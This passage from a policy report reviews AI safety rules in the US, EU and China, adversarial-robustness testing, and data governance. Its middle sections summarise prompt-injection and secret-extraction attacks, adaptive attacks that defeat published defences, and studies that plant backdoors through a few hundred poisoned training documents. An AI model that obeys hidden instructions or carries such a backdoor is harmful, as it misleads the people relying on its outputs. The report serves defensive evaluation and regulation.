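The framework is the developer's own policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that wrongly turned away 10,000 claimants would not normally meet this definition.

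California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer decides which tests the framework includes, so the state has less to enforce if the developer promises less.

The report on each model is closer to a model card. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it includes the model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put this information in an existing model card or in a system card, a longer document that also covers the safeguards around a model. A benefits agency could learn from the report whether the model officially supports Spanish, but probably not whether it resists hidden instructions in Spanish.

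The Illinois audit is the only one of its kind in US law, according to DLA Piper (2026), although members of Congress have proposed a federal version and Virginia is studying the idea. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that they report on whether the company substantially complies with the Act and how good its internal controls are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended.

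That is an improvement on self-reporting, since an auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised. But the auditor isn't required to attack the model. If the framework prescribes an easy test and the developer runs it every time, the developer should pass the audit.

### China's question banks

China sets numerical pass marks. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The authorities interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Tools used only within an organisation are exempt, so the rules probably do not cover a record summariser for hospital staff.

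China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. It then runs three main tests:

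1. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
2. It draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent.
3. It draws at least 300 harmless questions, some on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The third test is a good idea, because a model that refuses everything would pass the second. Staff must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable. A company that builds its service on someone else's model must use one that has already been through the filing process, so the rules cover the model as well as the finished service.

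Many of the 31 risks concern political content, so a high score may partly measure political censorship. The pass marks also don't account well for attackers who keep trying. If a model refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests and each rewording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but a skilled attacker would also choose them better than chance.

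### Which rules reach a particular deployment?

Of these rules, only Article 55 and China's assessment require tests of a model's behaviour. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but sets no pass mark, while China sets pass marks for tests that need not involve a determined attacker. Article 53 requires developers to document whatever testing they do, but does not require them to do any. The three state laws require developers to publish and follow their own policies, and Illinois also requires someone to check that they do.

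China's rules are also the only ones here that require tests of a particular public service. Samwald and colleagues expect evaluators to test a model with the tools and in the setting that people will probably use, but a developer with thousands of customers can't test each one's chatbot. The EU leaves testing of the finished product to its postponed high-risk rules. It has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI since August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but this doesn't make them harder to fool.

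### A benefits chatbot

Suppose a small Finnish software firm builds a chatbot that interviews people claiming housing benefit, reads the letters they upload and recommends whether they qualify. It rents access to a systemic-risk model whose developer has signed the Code. The firm worries that a claimant will upload a letter containing a hidden instruction to record a lower income.

| What the firm wants | Can it demand this from the developer? |
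|---|---|
| Intended uses, restrictions and input limits | Yes, and the developer should supply them without a request |
| How the developer cleaned its training data | Yes, in general terms |
| How much Finnish text the model learned from | Only if the firm shows that it needs to know, and the developer can plead trade secrecy |
| How often hidden instructions fooled the model | On the same conditions, but the developer may never have run that test |
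| The safety report sent to the AI Office | No, only any summary that the developer publishes |
| The model's parameters, for a white-box attack | No |
| A warning before the model changes | No specific right, though the developer must keep its documentation current |
| A test of the finished chatbot | No |

If the developer refuses to provide something it owes the firm, the firm can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page asks for a reasoned complaint, with supporting evidence where possible, and does not accept anonymous ones. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm may hesitate to report a supplier that its only product depends on.

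The firm's position should improve in December 2027. Its chatbot will count as high-risk because it assesses eligibility for benefits, so Article 25 of the Act will require the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. This requirement would probably not apply to a chatbot that only explained the application form. But the Act leaves the terms to negotiation, and a firm with a handful of customers has little bargaining power against a supplier with millions. A national government buying for all its agencies could ask for much more, including attack results and notice of changes.

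The same firm in Illinois would have no comparable right to information under the frontier law. It could read what the developer publishes, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three states.

In either place, the firm can still test its own product. It could take 500 sample letters in Finnish, hide an instruction in each, and count how often the chatbot records the wrong income.

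## How is adversarial robustness tested, and what does a pass show?

If the Finnish firm counted the incomes the chatbot recorded wrongly across 500 letters, it would be running a small adversarial-robustness test. If every income were correct, the firm would know that those 500 hidden instructions had failed, but not whether a claimant could write one that works. A tester can calculate the answer to that kind of question for some simple models, but nobody can for a language model, so how much a pass shows depends on the tester's effort and skill.

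### The steps of a test

A full test has six steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Choose the allowed change: what the attacker may alter, and by how much.
3. Search within those limits for the input that does the most damage.
4. Report how often the search succeeded, along with the limits and the effort spent.
5. Fix the weaknesses.
6. Retest with a new search aimed at the repaired system, since replaying the old attacks shows only that the fix stops those.

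Many realistic attacks fall between the white-box and black-box extremes. Vassilev and colleagues call these gray-box attacks. The attacker might, for example, know what type of model a vendor uses but not its parameters. Keeping such details secret protects a model less than a vendor might hope, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attack built on one model often works on another. A tester who can get white-box access should therefore use it, even if outsiders are unlikely to have it.

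The allowed change is harder to get right. Image researchers usually let the attacker alter every colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255, which people barely notice. This makes the search easy to automate, but real attackers don't have to stay within that limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring images. A detector could pass at 8/255 and still miss a phishing page with a cropped logo. For the hospital risk score, a sensible limit would be the number of false diagnosis codes an attacker can add.

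### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases for which a model gives the right answer under every change up to a set limit, which researchers usually write as ε.

Suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 unaltered scans correctly, and for 300 of those the tester finds an allowed change that makes the model misread the scan. The model's robust accuracy is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 percent. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines the attack success rate to exclude scans the model had already misread, so that rate is 300 out of 900, or 33 percent. A vendor who reports only the attack success rate hides the model's errors on unaltered scans.

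A search may also miss the worst change, so the robust accuracy a tester reports is an upper bound on the true figure. A better search can lower the reported figure but not raise it.

Even on simple tasks, models trained to resist attack make many errors when attacked. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The models got 82 to 94 percent of unaltered pictures right, but only 27 to 64 percent under attack at 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests its software on ten models from a public leaderboard, and these models range from 43 to 71 percent under the same limit. The leaderboard ranks models on one kind of allowed change, and testing several kinds revealed worst cases that testing one kind had missed.

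Making a model robust also tends to make it less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, every robust CIFAR-10 model was less accurate on such pictures than an ordinary model of the same design, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the directly matched pairs. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Even if it is avoidable, a company choosing among today's models has to account for it.

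An average can also conceal cases that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller planted such cases by mislabeling 1 percent of a model's training pictures, choosing ones likely to be borderline for the model. After adversarial training, an allowed change could push 91 percent of the planted pictures that the model had learned back to their true class, while the standard attack succeeded on 37 percent of ordinary pictures. The researchers created these weak cases themselves, so the 91 percent figure is not an estimate of the risk to any real group of pictures or patients. But the model's overall robust accuracy had barely changed, so a buyer looking only at overall accuracy would not have noticed the weak cases. A hospital could reasonably ask for separate results for patients near the cutoff.

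### Where arithmetic is enough

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the score moves furthest when every change pushes it in the same direction. The largest possible shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights and the bars mean that minus signs don't count.

If a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.03, the score can move by up to 0.3, because the absolute weights add up to 10. That is enough to overturn a decision with a margin of 0.2, although no single feature moves the score by more than 0.0003. The attack becomes possible once ε exceeds 0.02.

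Random errors of the same size would be almost harmless. If every feature moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, which is about a twentieth of the margin. So a tester who added random noise to the data could run the model for years without seeing the failure that an attacker can produce at will.

The same reasoning applies to the Veterans Affairs risk score, because converting its total into a probability doesn't change which patients rank higher. If a patient is 1.2 points below the cutoff and the three heaviest codes a clinic could falsely add are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, then it takes three false codes to reach the cutoff. This is a proof as long as each code adds a fixed amount, and it takes almost no computation, so a vendor of such a score has little excuse for not reporting it.

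### Certified bounds

A neural network has no formula this simple, so testers usually run a program that adjusts the input step by step towards a wrong answer. The program can find failures but can't rule them out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that finding none shows only that one specific attack failed. Many defences that looked sound at first have failed against stronger attacks.

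Certification aims to prove that no change within a given distance can alter the model's answer. Exact methods determine whether such a change exists for any input, but Vassilev and colleagues list heavy computation and poor scaling to large models among the limits of formal verification. Conservative methods scale better because they can leave inputs uncertified, including some that are safe.

Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works on large networks. It makes thousands of copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the prediction. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change can shift the mix of answers only slightly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction stays the same for any change smaller than

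R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the amount of noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. If the most common answer is more probable, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

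The radius measures the total change across the picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. A radius of 1 covers an attacker who changes one colour value by the full 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 8 gives a total of about 12, so a certificate of radius 1 gives no guarantee against the whole-picture changes that leaderboard tests allow.

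*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports recent results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard smoothed model classified 74.4 percent of the pictures correctly with no attack. It gave certified correct answers for 64.4 percent at radius 0.5 and 52.4 percent at radius 1, up from 49 and 37 percent in the 2019 paper. At radius 2 it certified none, while the new method, which varies the noise from picture to picture, certified 17 percent. The new method did slightly worse than the standard model at the smaller radii.

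These guarantees take time to compute. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, Sun and colleagues took an average of 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a small picture with the standard method and 23 seconds with their own. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample.

Certificates can understate how well a model resists the attacks people actually try. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), an intrusion detection system's measured robustness was higher than its certified robustness in every comparison, by up to about 30 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because the measured figure left out cases the system had already got wrong.

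A certificate appeals to a regulator because anyone can refute it with one counterexample. A claim of 60 percent robust accuracy can't be refuted this way because it already allows for failures. The certificate, however, covers only small numerical changes, so it gives a benefits agency no assurance about a reworded sentence.

### Red-teaming a language model

The size of a change is hard to define for text, because adding one word can reverse a letter's meaning, while adding a paragraph may not change it. Testers of language models therefore define the failure, such as recording the wrong income, and have people or programs try to cause it.

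Testers then have to judge the answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated judges can be unreliable, because they are also models and the same kinds of attack can fool them. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the rate p at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound, so 500 letters without a successful attack would give the Finnish firm a bound of about 0.6 percent.

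If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To show that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a firm would need to test about 30,000 attempts and see none succeed.

These calculations overstate the strength of the evidence from most tests, because the attempts are rarely independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones the tester tried, and an attacker can try other kinds.

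*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the type of defence matters. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an automated attacker that learned from each failed attempt. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attempts, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three commercial models with their default safety settings revealed all their secrets, two of them within ten rounds.

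One defence held. It used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02 percent. The design is a better reason for confidence than that number, because the code still checks the answer even if an attacker has manipulated the model. But such a filter works only if the developer knows in advance what must not appear. It would miss a benefits chatbot recording too low an income, because the answer would look normal.

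### Testers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Some of the defences targeted prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model processes. One repeated the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model would not lose track of it. Attacks on this defence succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time in a fixed test, but more than 95 percent of the time in adaptive testing. For MetaSecAlign, which trained the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Filters that were themselves trained models did little better, unlike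 the plain program code that withstood 15,000 attempts.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A large group has an advantage because only one member has to succeed, but real attackers have the same advantage when they share what works.

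Later work found the same pattern with a smaller gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive testing of seven defences on a small open model raised the average of the highest attack success rates from 21.7 to 41.8 percent. Attack success rates reached up to 50 percent against the defences that had done best on the fixed test, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71, 95 and 96 percent against those three. The two teams used different models and attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that attack success rates depend on the tester as well as the defence.

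Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Few people trying to cheat a benefits office have either. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks at least helps catch attackers who copy old tricks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing before release can raise the effort an attack needs beyond what most attackers will make. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. A good test can therefore show that an attack takes a lot of effort, but not that it is impossible. The effort needed may also fall sharply once somebody posts a working attack online.

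### Road signs on real cars

Laboratory results can also overstate a system's vulnerability. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published methods could hide road signs from four car models made by best-selling US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used publicly available AI models to prepare altered stop signs and speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, AI model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

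That average would be little comfort to some drivers. Against certain functions in certain cars, an attack worked every time.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the camera every time the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car takes ten independent looks. An attack that hides the sign from 90 percent of looks would succeed only 35 percent of the time, while a false sign that fools just 10 percent of looks would succeed 65 percent of the time. When the researchers accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90 percent under earlier measures to 6.6 percent or less, even with white-box access.

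A later field test fits this explanation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that people take for advertisements or graffiti but that a car recognizes as road signs. In the test, the images fooled the sign-recognition systems of two commercial vehicles 97 percent of the time. The method was also newer, so memory may not account for the whole difference from the earlier 6.67 percent. A car maker that tested only attacks that hide signs could have reported an excellent result and missed this weakness.

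Evidence for defences on the road is more limited. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a new training method doubled correct readings of an altered speed-limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16. The 16 readings came from four models, each tested at four distances. Even if the readings were independent, the true rate of correct readings could be between about 48 and 93 percent. The researchers had also designed the altered sign to fool other models and left adaptive attacks for future work, so the result is closer to a pass on a fixed list of attacks than to a proven defence.

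An approval authority that wants to know how a car behaves should have the car itself tested. Tests of the model alone can find weaknesses early and cheaply, but they can also overstate the danger from one attack and miss another.

### What a regulator could specify

The EU's AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of resilience and leaves the details of the test to standards and providers. A regulator could be much more specific without choosing the testing software. For a hospital risk score, the specification might look like this:

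| Item | Possible requirement | What a vendor could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A clinic employee who can add diagnosis codes and see the resulting score | Test only against outsiders who can't reach the records |
| Allowed change | Up to three false codes per patient | Allow one |
| Testing budget | Ten working days, with full access to the model and freedom to adapt | Replay a list of old attacks in an afternoon |
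| Independence | A tester whose pay and future work don't depend on the result | Hire whoever finds least |
| Pass mark | False codes lift no more than 2 percent of patients over the cutoff | Choose the threshold after seeing the result |

Most of these items could become general rules. Any high-stakes system could have a written threat model, a minimum budget and an independent tester who is free to adapt. The pass mark could not, because 60 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, three false codes and one success in 500 letters have no common unit. Vassilev and colleagues find that published results are routinely impossible to compare even within a single field, because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because they say it depends on the use.

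The right level also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary model reads 95 percent of unaltered scans correctly and none of the altered ones, while a hardened model reads 89 percent of unaltered scans and 60 percent of altered ones correctly. The hardened model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 9 percent of scans. A fraud detector might well face that many hostile inputs, but a hospital's X-ray department almost certainly doesn't. A strict pass mark for robustness could therefore leave the hospital's patients worse off, unless the rare attacks did far more damage than ordinary mistakes.

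A pass mark also goes out of date whenever someone publishes a better attack. Governments can still set pass marks, as China has for chatbots, but a fixed mark rewards companies for tailoring their systems to the test.

Regulators could instead set a separate pass mark for each use, require results at several attack strengths, and retest systems when better attacks appear. This would be fairly easy for a linear risk score, because the tester can calculate the worst case exactly. But no achievable score would justify trusting a chatbot that reads claimants' letters to decide a payment on its own. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers who expose a model to untrusted text may want to assume that hidden instructions will sometimes work. In a benefits office, that could mean checking the recorded income against tax records before paying a claim.

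## What does secure data governance involve, and can it be checked?

The three aims of data governance are to ensure that the data suits the system's purpose, to prevent tampering, and to keep personal details in the data from leaking. A measure that serves one aim may not help with the others, or may work against them.

| Aim | How it could fail at the hospital | A measure that helps | What the measure leaves unsolved |
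|---|---|---|---|
| Data fit for the purpose | The records omit people who rarely see a doctor | Comparing the records with the population the hospital serves | Someone may have altered the records |
| Protection from tampering | A contractor rewrites old diagnoses | A log of every change and who made it | The original diagnoses may have been wrong |
| Protection from exposure | An outsider learns that a particular person's record was in the training set | Removing identifying and sensitive details | Without details such as ethnicity, nobody can check for bias |

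The EU's AI Act covers data's fitness for its intended use mainly in Article 10 and data tampering in Article 15. Personal data also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

### Article 10

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will be used, so a vendor can't assume that records from a Madrid teaching hospital are suitable for rural clinics in Finland. Providers may combine datasets to meet these criteria.

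Providers must also document where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, what is missing, and what they assume it measures. That assumption is easy to overlook. If a vendor treats past spending on a patient as a measure of illness, the score would underestimate how ill people are if they had trouble getting care, even if the vendor's records were complete and accurate.

Article 10 also requires providers to look for and take appropriate measures against biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The requirement applies especially to feedback loops. For example, a patient who gets a call from the nurse may have more tests, which add diagnoses and raise the next score, while a patient who was missed gains no new diagnoses.

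The Act sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently representative", which is reasonable because the right sample depends on the use. Even a proportionate sample can be too small. If a group makes up 2 percent of 1,000 test patients, it has 20 members. If all 20 later fall seriously ill and the score misses two of them, the observed miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. A vendor that wants to know how well its score works for that group has to test far more of the group's members than a proportionate sample would include.

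### Permission to look for bias

A company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. A hospital that has bought a risk score can now use the exception to check the score on its own patients.

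*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets strict conditions. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, limit reuse, and keep the data from any other party. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

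According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the EU's data-protection authorities objected that the European Commission's draft allowed this processing when it was "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". The final text restored the stricter wording. Outside the high-risk category, the authorities also wanted the exception limited to serious risks. The final text limits it to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, which may be broader than the authorities wanted.

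Article 4a gives the organisations it newly covers a permission but no duty, so a hospital that would prefer not to know how its score treats different groups doesn't have to use the permission. The score's provider will still have to look for bias under Article 10 once the high-risk requirements apply.

### Guarding the data

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and most of its advice comes from ordinary computer security. For a hospital's training records, the main measures would be:

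- **Provenance records.** The hospital logs where each batch of data came from and every later change. Staff can add entries to the log but can't delete any.
- **Integrity checks.** Software computes a hash of each file and compares it with the stored one. If the database fails its check before a training run, the hospital stops the run and investigates.
- **Digital signatures.** Anyone who revises the data signs the new version, which makes it possible to trace a bad change to a person.
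- **Access control.** The hospital sorts its data by sensitivity, encrypts it, and lets staff see or edit only what they are authorised to.
- **Separate test data.** No record used to train the model appears in the data used to evaluate it.

Training and test data can share patients even when no record is in both. If a patient has been in hospital three times, two stays might end up in the training data and the third in the test data. The model may then partly recognise the patient, and the test will overstate how well it works on new patients. The hospital can avoid this by assigning all of a patient's records to the same set.

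In March 2026, agencies from eight countries followed this with guidance on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until it passes tests for malicious content. It also recommends that organisations keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components.

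Some of the advice is weaker than it looks. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known" compromised data, but a supplier that never looks for tampering can honestly certify this. They also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack, but an attacker could exploit this assumption by shifting data slowly, a tactic the FDA's draft on medical devices warns about.

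The agencies acknowledge that filtering text from the web is "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly. A hospital can follow that advice when it builds its own risk score, but not when it rents a chatbot built on a general-purpose model.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a data-poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had often measured the threat as a percentage, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to plant far more text. The team trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create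 a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when someone used a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier work assumed an attacker controlled 0.1 percent, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

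Spot checks are unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on roughly 155 million documents. A random sample of 4,000, the minimum that China requires chatbot companies to check, would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. A company that found one could still pass China's check.

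The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is also easy to notice. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Nobody has shown publicly whether the figure of 250 holds for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

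In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models, so a hospital could not have identified the corrupted model by comparing benchmark scores on two model cards.

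Checking the models' answers worked better. Alber and colleagues compared them with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The method's overall score implies that about one in five alarms was false, which might be tolerable for a tool that drafts text for a doctor to review.

It is less clear how often attackers poison real systems. The NCSC-NZ guidance states that adversaries are already doing it, but its case study doesn't name a victim.

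### The EU's public summaries

Outsiders can't inspect most training data, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the AI Office. The requirement doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as a hospital risk score. The template covers the developer and model, the data sources, and how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and it has no section on protection against tampering.

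The duty began in August 2025 for new models, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that their group had found 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and thought 20 were missing. The group's later running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and 46 missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but the later list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

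The timing strongly suggests that enforcement mattered, although developers also released more models during the year. This is the clearest evidence that a data rule has changed what companies do, but it only shows a change in what they publish. There seems to be no public evidence that a rule has led any company to collect better data or guard it more carefully, and there can be none from Article 10 until it applies.

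Many of the summaries are also poor. The researchers grade each one on up to 242 points, for transparency and usefulness. Small developers of open models, such as France's Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got some of the best grades. Every summary they have graded from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness. A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers also deduct points for optional fields left blank. But some answers were evasive. Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" when asked whether it had trained a model on public data.

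In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and that none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. A firm building on one of these models couldn't find out whether the model had been trained on data from a site later found to be poisoned. The source records that the ETSI standard recommends would show this, but only the developer has them.

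The Commission will not audit the content behind the summaries, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Under a similar disclosure law in California, the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data only broadly, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

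### Audits and tests for leaks

Dataset documentation has the same weakness as these summaries. A reader can spot a missing age group or an implausible total, but can't tell whether the description matches the data. An auditor with access to the hospital's records could compare a sample of the data with the original patient files, recompute the hashes, and check the change log for unexplained edits. The auditor still couldn't rule out poisoning, since a false diagnosis a clinic entered years ago would match in the patient files and the training data.

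Leakage is easier to test for, given the right access. The NCSC-NZ guidance lists three kinds of attack: inferring general facts about the training data, working out whether a particular record was in it, and extracting the data itself. To test for the second kind, a tester could mix 1,000 records from the training data with 1,000 similar ones the model never saw, then use the model's answers to try to tell which are which. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a result of 51 percent is reassuring and 80 percent is not. But even if the average is 51 percent, the attack could still identify a few patients with rare diseases almost every time.

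Differential privacy, one of the techniques the NSA and its partners recommend, mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about whether any one person's record was in the training data. The developer adds random noise during training, so that including or omitting the record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This ε, called the "privacy budget", is unrelated to the ε in attack tests. If outsiders start out 50 percent sure that a record was in the data, the model can make them at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure. That is about 52 percent when ε is 0.1, 73 percent when it is 1, and over 99 percent when it is 5. A vendor's claim to "use differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of ε. Adding more noise increases privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

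None of this protects against an ordinary break-in. A thief who copies the hospital's database has no need to attack the model.

### When security prevents scrutiny

Suppose the vendor of the hospital score obtains patients' ethnicity under Article 4a. It finds that the score misses 12 percent of seriously ill patients in one group and 6 percent in the other groups, repairs the score, and deletes the ethnicity data as the law requires. A year later an auditor asks whether the repair worked. The vendor can produce its report, but nobody can repeat the calculation. If the vendor had kept the data, the auditor could check the repair, but a thief could also steal a list of patients by ethnicity.

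Disclosing training sources creates a similar conflict. A full list of the websites a developer crawls would help authors and firms that build on the model, but it would also show attackers which sites to tamper with before the next crawl. Even the leakage test above requires a sensitive list of whose records the model was trained on.

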